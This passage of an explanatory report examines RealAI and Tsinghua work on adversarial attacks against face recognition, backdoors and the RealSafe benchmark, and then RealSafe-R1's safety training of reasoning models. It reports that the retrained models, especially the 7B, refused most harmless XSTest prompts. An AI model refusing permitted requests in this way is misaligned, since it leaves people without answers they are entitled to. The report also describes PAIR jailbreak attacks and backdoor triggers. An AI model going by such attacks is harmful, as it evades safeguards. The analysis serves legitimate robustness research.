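Another defence is adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the face recognition model's training data. Dong considered this the most effective defence known in 2021, but warned that models trained against one kind of attack often perform badly against others. Dong was more critical of cleaning up or recompressing the picture before the model processes it, because an attacker who knows about that step can easily work around it.

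Zhou and colleagues also tried their 2025 attack on three face recognition models hardened against adversarial examples. It fooled them in 63% to 74% of cases, compared with 56% to 61% for the ordinary versions. The older attacks also did better on the hardened models. Different thresholds may partly explain this, and it doesn't prove that hardening makes a model weaker, but nothing in these figures suggests that it helped. With the liveness check included, the new attack still succeeded in 49% of cases on average.

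## What is RealSafe, and has RealAI shaped Chinese standards?

RealAI sells RealSafe, a platform that checks customers' AI models for security weaknesses and helps fix them. Tsinghua researchers used the same name for a free code library for studying adversarial examples. The name appeared again in 2025 in RealSafe-R1, a set of language models that researchers from RealAI, Tsinghua and two other universities trained to refuse harmful requests. Some people worked on more than one of these projects, but good results for the library or the language models are not evidence that the commercial platform works.

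### The commercial platform

In March 2021, two months after the phone test publicised the need for security testing, Cheng (2021) reported in the China Daily article *RealAI says next-gen AI needed for China tech edge* that RealAI had upgraded RealSafe, so an earlier version must already have existed. Cheng described RealSafe as the world's first enterprise-level AI security platform, equivalent to anti-virus software and firewalls for AI models. Tian Tian, RealAI's chief executive, said the platform could attack and defend algorithms and check for backdoors.

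The company is the only source for these claims. Cheng cites no customer, test result or outside review of the platform. The article's other expert, Zhang Bo, was president of the Tsinghua institute from which RealAI grew, and spoke generally about the limits of current AI.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training. For example, a face recognition model could identify everyone correctly, except that it mistakes anyone wearing a particular pair of yellow glasses for the company's director. RealAI's printed glasses, by contrast, exploit an unintended weakness. Backdoor detection matters to companies that buy models, because an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a rule that only a secret trigger activates.

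The comparison with anti-virus software is generous. Anti-virus software works largely by recognising malicious files that somebody has seen before, but an attacker can compute a new adversarial pattern for each victim and take a known defence into account. A testing platform can show only that a model resisted the attacks it ran, so a model that passes may still fail against a new one.

Cheng does not mention what a customer submits, which attacks the platform runs or what its report contains, all of which a buyer would need to know to interpret a result. If a bank lets the platform send pictures to its face recognition system but doesn't hand over the model, the platform can run only black-box attacks. A good result would then not show what an attacker with a stolen copy of the model could do. Similarly, a test that slightly alters digital photos would not show whether the system resists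 an attacker wearing printed glasses.

RealAI's RealGuard may be a more direct defense against the glasses than RealSafe. *RealAI Reviews*, a listing on the software-review site G2, describes RealSafe as a general security platform for AI and RealGuard as a separate product, a firewall for face recognition. RealGuard sounds like the extra module that RealAI recommended after the phone test. The listing is weak evidence, though, because RealAI may have supplied the text.

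It is also unclear how much RealAI still sells under the RealSafe name. Beijing Youth Daily's August 2026 profile describes a similar combination of attack and defence, now for large language models, but doesn't mention RealSafe. In the profile, Tian said the company hopes to develop new security products as AI moves into robots.

### The Tsinghua code library

Much more has been published about the code library. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues introduced RealSafe as a research platform for testing image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "crab". They presented the work in 2020 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Their slides give only Tsinghua affiliations, although Dong, Zihao Xiao and Zhu Jun all later worked on RealAI's glasses paper.

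The library is now almost certainly the one called ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. *ARES*, a description on the Chinese code-hosting site OpenI, cites the same conference paper and lists the same ready-trained models, eight for each of two picture collections. The slides direct readers to a repository named "realsafe" in the Tsinghua group's GitHub account, thu-ml, which now hosts ARES. thu-ml's *ARES 2.0* (2020) was created on 19 March 2020, about three months before the conference. This fits a renaming, because GitHub keeps a repository's creation date when its owner renames it.

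The current version, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, also covers object detection, in which a model locates and names things in a picture. It includes tools for training models to resist attacks. Anyone can use the code for free, but as of March 2025 the last recorded change was in October 2023.

### Why the benchmark draws curves

Dong and Fu's team built the benchmark because attacks and defences had been overtaking each other for years. In 2014 researchers published an attack that needed only one step:

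$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is its correct category, $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $L$ measures how wrong that answer is. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The attack changes every pixel in its given direction by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$. Developers responded with adversarial training. Attackers then took many small steps instead of one, and by 2018 they were designing attacks to beat particular defences.

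A defence could therefore look strong simply because its inventors had tested it against an old attack. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 defences under stated conditions, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They measured accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered pictures that the model still classifies correctly:

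$$A(\varepsilon, t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f\left(x_i^{(\varepsilon,t)}\right) = y_i \right]$$

Here, $N$ is the number of pictures and $x_i^{(\varepsilon,t)}$ is picture $i$ after an attack that takes $t$ steps and changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The bracket is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The team drew one curve by varying $\varepsilon$, the size of the permitted change, and another by varying the strength of the attack, such as its number of steps. Suppose that one defence keeps 80% accuracy when each pixel may change by 2 units out of 255, but only 20% when it may change by 8, while another keeps 65% and 45%. The first defence is more accurate at 2 units but less accurate at 8, so a single score would hide how the ranking depends on the size of change tested.

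Attack strength also matters. A defence that keeps 60% accuracy after ten steps of an attack but 5% after a thousand only slows the attacker down. A defence whose accuracy barely falls as the steps increase is more reassuring, because this suggests that extra effort gains the attacker little. The result still applies only to the attacks tested.

This is a good standard for judging a commercial testing product, but a high benchmark score would not show that a phone can resist RealAI's glasses. The benchmark allows slight changes to every pixel, while the glasses make large changes to a small part of the picture, and those changes must still work after printing. The benchmark's models also choose from a fixed list of categories, whereas a phone does not. Some attacks in thu-ml's repository use only the model's final answers, but they usually need far more of them than a locked phone gives.

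### Training RealSafe-R1 to refuse

RealSafe-R1 is a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is unrelated to face recognition. DeepSeek had published DeepSeek-R1's weights and several smaller models trained on its output. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained five of these smaller models, which have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights.

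The researchers had noticed that DeepSeek-R1 would often note in its reasoning that a request might be illegal, and then help anyway. It could apparently recognise the danger but had not learned how to respond. They first tried giving the model written safety policies for different kinds of request, but it sometimes got around them by classifying a harmful request in a more lenient category.

A simpler instruction worked better. The team collected clearly harmful requests, some of them disguised, from existing research datasets and gave them to the full DeepSeek-R1. They told it to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse plainly if it found an obvious one. They discarded responses without a clear refusal, which left 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a refusal, 10,000 for direct requests and 5,000 for disguised ones.

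The researchers trained the smaller models on these examples once, in batches of 128, which took only about 117 weight updates. Because DeepSeek-R1 had written the examples, they resembled the text from which the smaller models had learned to reason. The researchers argue that training on such text protects reasoning ability better than training on short, ready-made refusals, which would teach the models a different writing style.

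### How much safer the models became

After retraining, the 32B model's harmfulness score on 313 plainly harmful requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The team also tested both versions with PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request to get round a refusal. Under that attack the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so the retrained model under attack was still about as harmful as the original was without one.

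The score of 0.00 also makes the model look safer than it was in a more realistic test. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 254 harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The original 32B model complied fully with 49.8% of them, and the retrained version complied with 31.8%.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so the researchers also used XSTest, a test with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. A good model should answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones, so there should be a wide gap between its compliance rates on the two sets.

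| Model size | Full compliance with safe prompts | Full compliance with unsafe prompts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 78.4% → 18.4% | 52.5% → 9.5% | 25.9 → 8.9 |
| 7B | 90.0% → 9.6% | 54.5% → 1.5% | 35.5 → 8.1 |
| 8B | 90.8% → 56.8% | 66.0% → 10.5% | 24.8 → 46.3 |
| 14B | 94.0% → 74.8% | 68.5% → 9.0% | 25.5 → 65.8 |
| 32B | 94.0% → 79.2% | 69.0% → 15.5% | 25.0 → 63.7 |

The three larger models became better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, but they also answered fewer safe prompts in full. The 32B model answered 198 of the 250 safe prompts in full, down from 235. The two smallest models became worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, and the 7B model answered only 24 safe prompts in full. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as "slight", which understates all of these results and is plainly wrong for the 7B model.

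The training data probably explains much of this. Every example ended in a refusal, so the data included no requests that sounded dangerous but deserved an answer. Repeating the training with such requests and helpful answers added would test this explanation.

A model can refuse plainly harmful requests without refusing many safe ones. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size from Alibaba, scored 0.04 on the plainly harmful requests and complied fully with 96.0% of the safe prompts. But it did badly under PAIR, with a score of 0.75. RealSafe-R1's advantage was therefore its resistance to disguised requests.

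### Was reasoning ability preserved?

Zhang and colleagues state in their title that the training did not compromise reasoning, which is nearly right. The 32B model's average over five general tests rose from 69.65 to 70.32, but one of those tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The average of the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, fell from 71.0 to 69.9. Four of the five model sizes lost between about 0.8 and 1.9 points on this four-test average, and the 14B model gained 1.2.

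Some of these changes may be chance. The 32B model's score fell from 73.57 to 70.12 on a set of only 30 hard mathematics problems, a difference of about one problem. The programming scores are slightly stronger evidence of a real change, since they fell at all five model sizes, by between 0.6 and 3.6 points.

These tests can't detect the training's main drawback, which is that the model refuses safe prompts that sound dangerous, because mathematics problems don't sound dangerous. The 7B model refused most of the safe prompts in XSTest but still solved 95% of the problems in another mathematics test. A nurse asking about overdoses, for example, might get no answer.

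Dong, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this kind of trade-off in *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026), an interview with the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Researchers call the loss of performance that comes with safety training the "alignment tax". Dong said that STAIR, an earlier method, reduces this tax effectively by letting a model reason before it decides whether to refuse, though this takes longer. The RealSafe-R1 team took its way of choosing prompts from STAIR. In the same interview, Dong criticised the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model for treating many normal requests as unsafe, which is also RealSafe-R1's main weakness.

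### Chinese standards

A company can influence a standard to different degrees. It may be listed as a drafting organisation (起草单位), which shows that it took part but not what it contributed. Its test methods may appear in the standard, and comparing the text with the company's earlier publications could establish this. Or the standard may lead manufacturers to change their products, but showing that would require evidence from the products themselves.

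The most relevant national standard is GB/T 42888-2023, on assessing the security of machine learning algorithms. Code of China's *GB/T 42888-2023 Information security technology* (2023), a catalogue entry for an English translation, lists it as valid and in force since 1 March 2024. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so companies don't automatically have to follow it. RealAI's business is closely related to the subject, but this doesn't show that the company helped draft the standard. The list of drafters in the standard's foreword would show whether it did.

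Tsinghua University is one of the organisations behind 全国信息安全标准化技术委员会's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper on AI security standards from a working group of the national committee known as TC260. Companies belonging to Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba also took part. Tsinghua is much larger than the institute from which RealAI grew, so the university's participation does not show that RealAI took part. The white paper also describes and recommends practices without setting requirements that products must meet.

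RealAI's role in Chinese standards is therefore unconfirmed, from drafting to effects on products, though it may well have helped draft some of them. Similarly, signing the safety commitments of China's AI industry alliance would show only that a company had made a promise.

There is slightly better evidence that the Tsinghua researchers have influenced AI developers. By Dong's own account to DeepTech, OpenAI used the group's attack methods to test its o1 model. DeepTech also reports that STAIR contributed to the safety training of DeepSeek-R1. That probably refers to RealSafe-R1, which outsiders made from DeepSeek's published weights, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek changed its own model.

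For phones, the signs of influence are even weaker. Google's test protocol for Android face unlock still doesn't cover special patterns like the one on the glasses.
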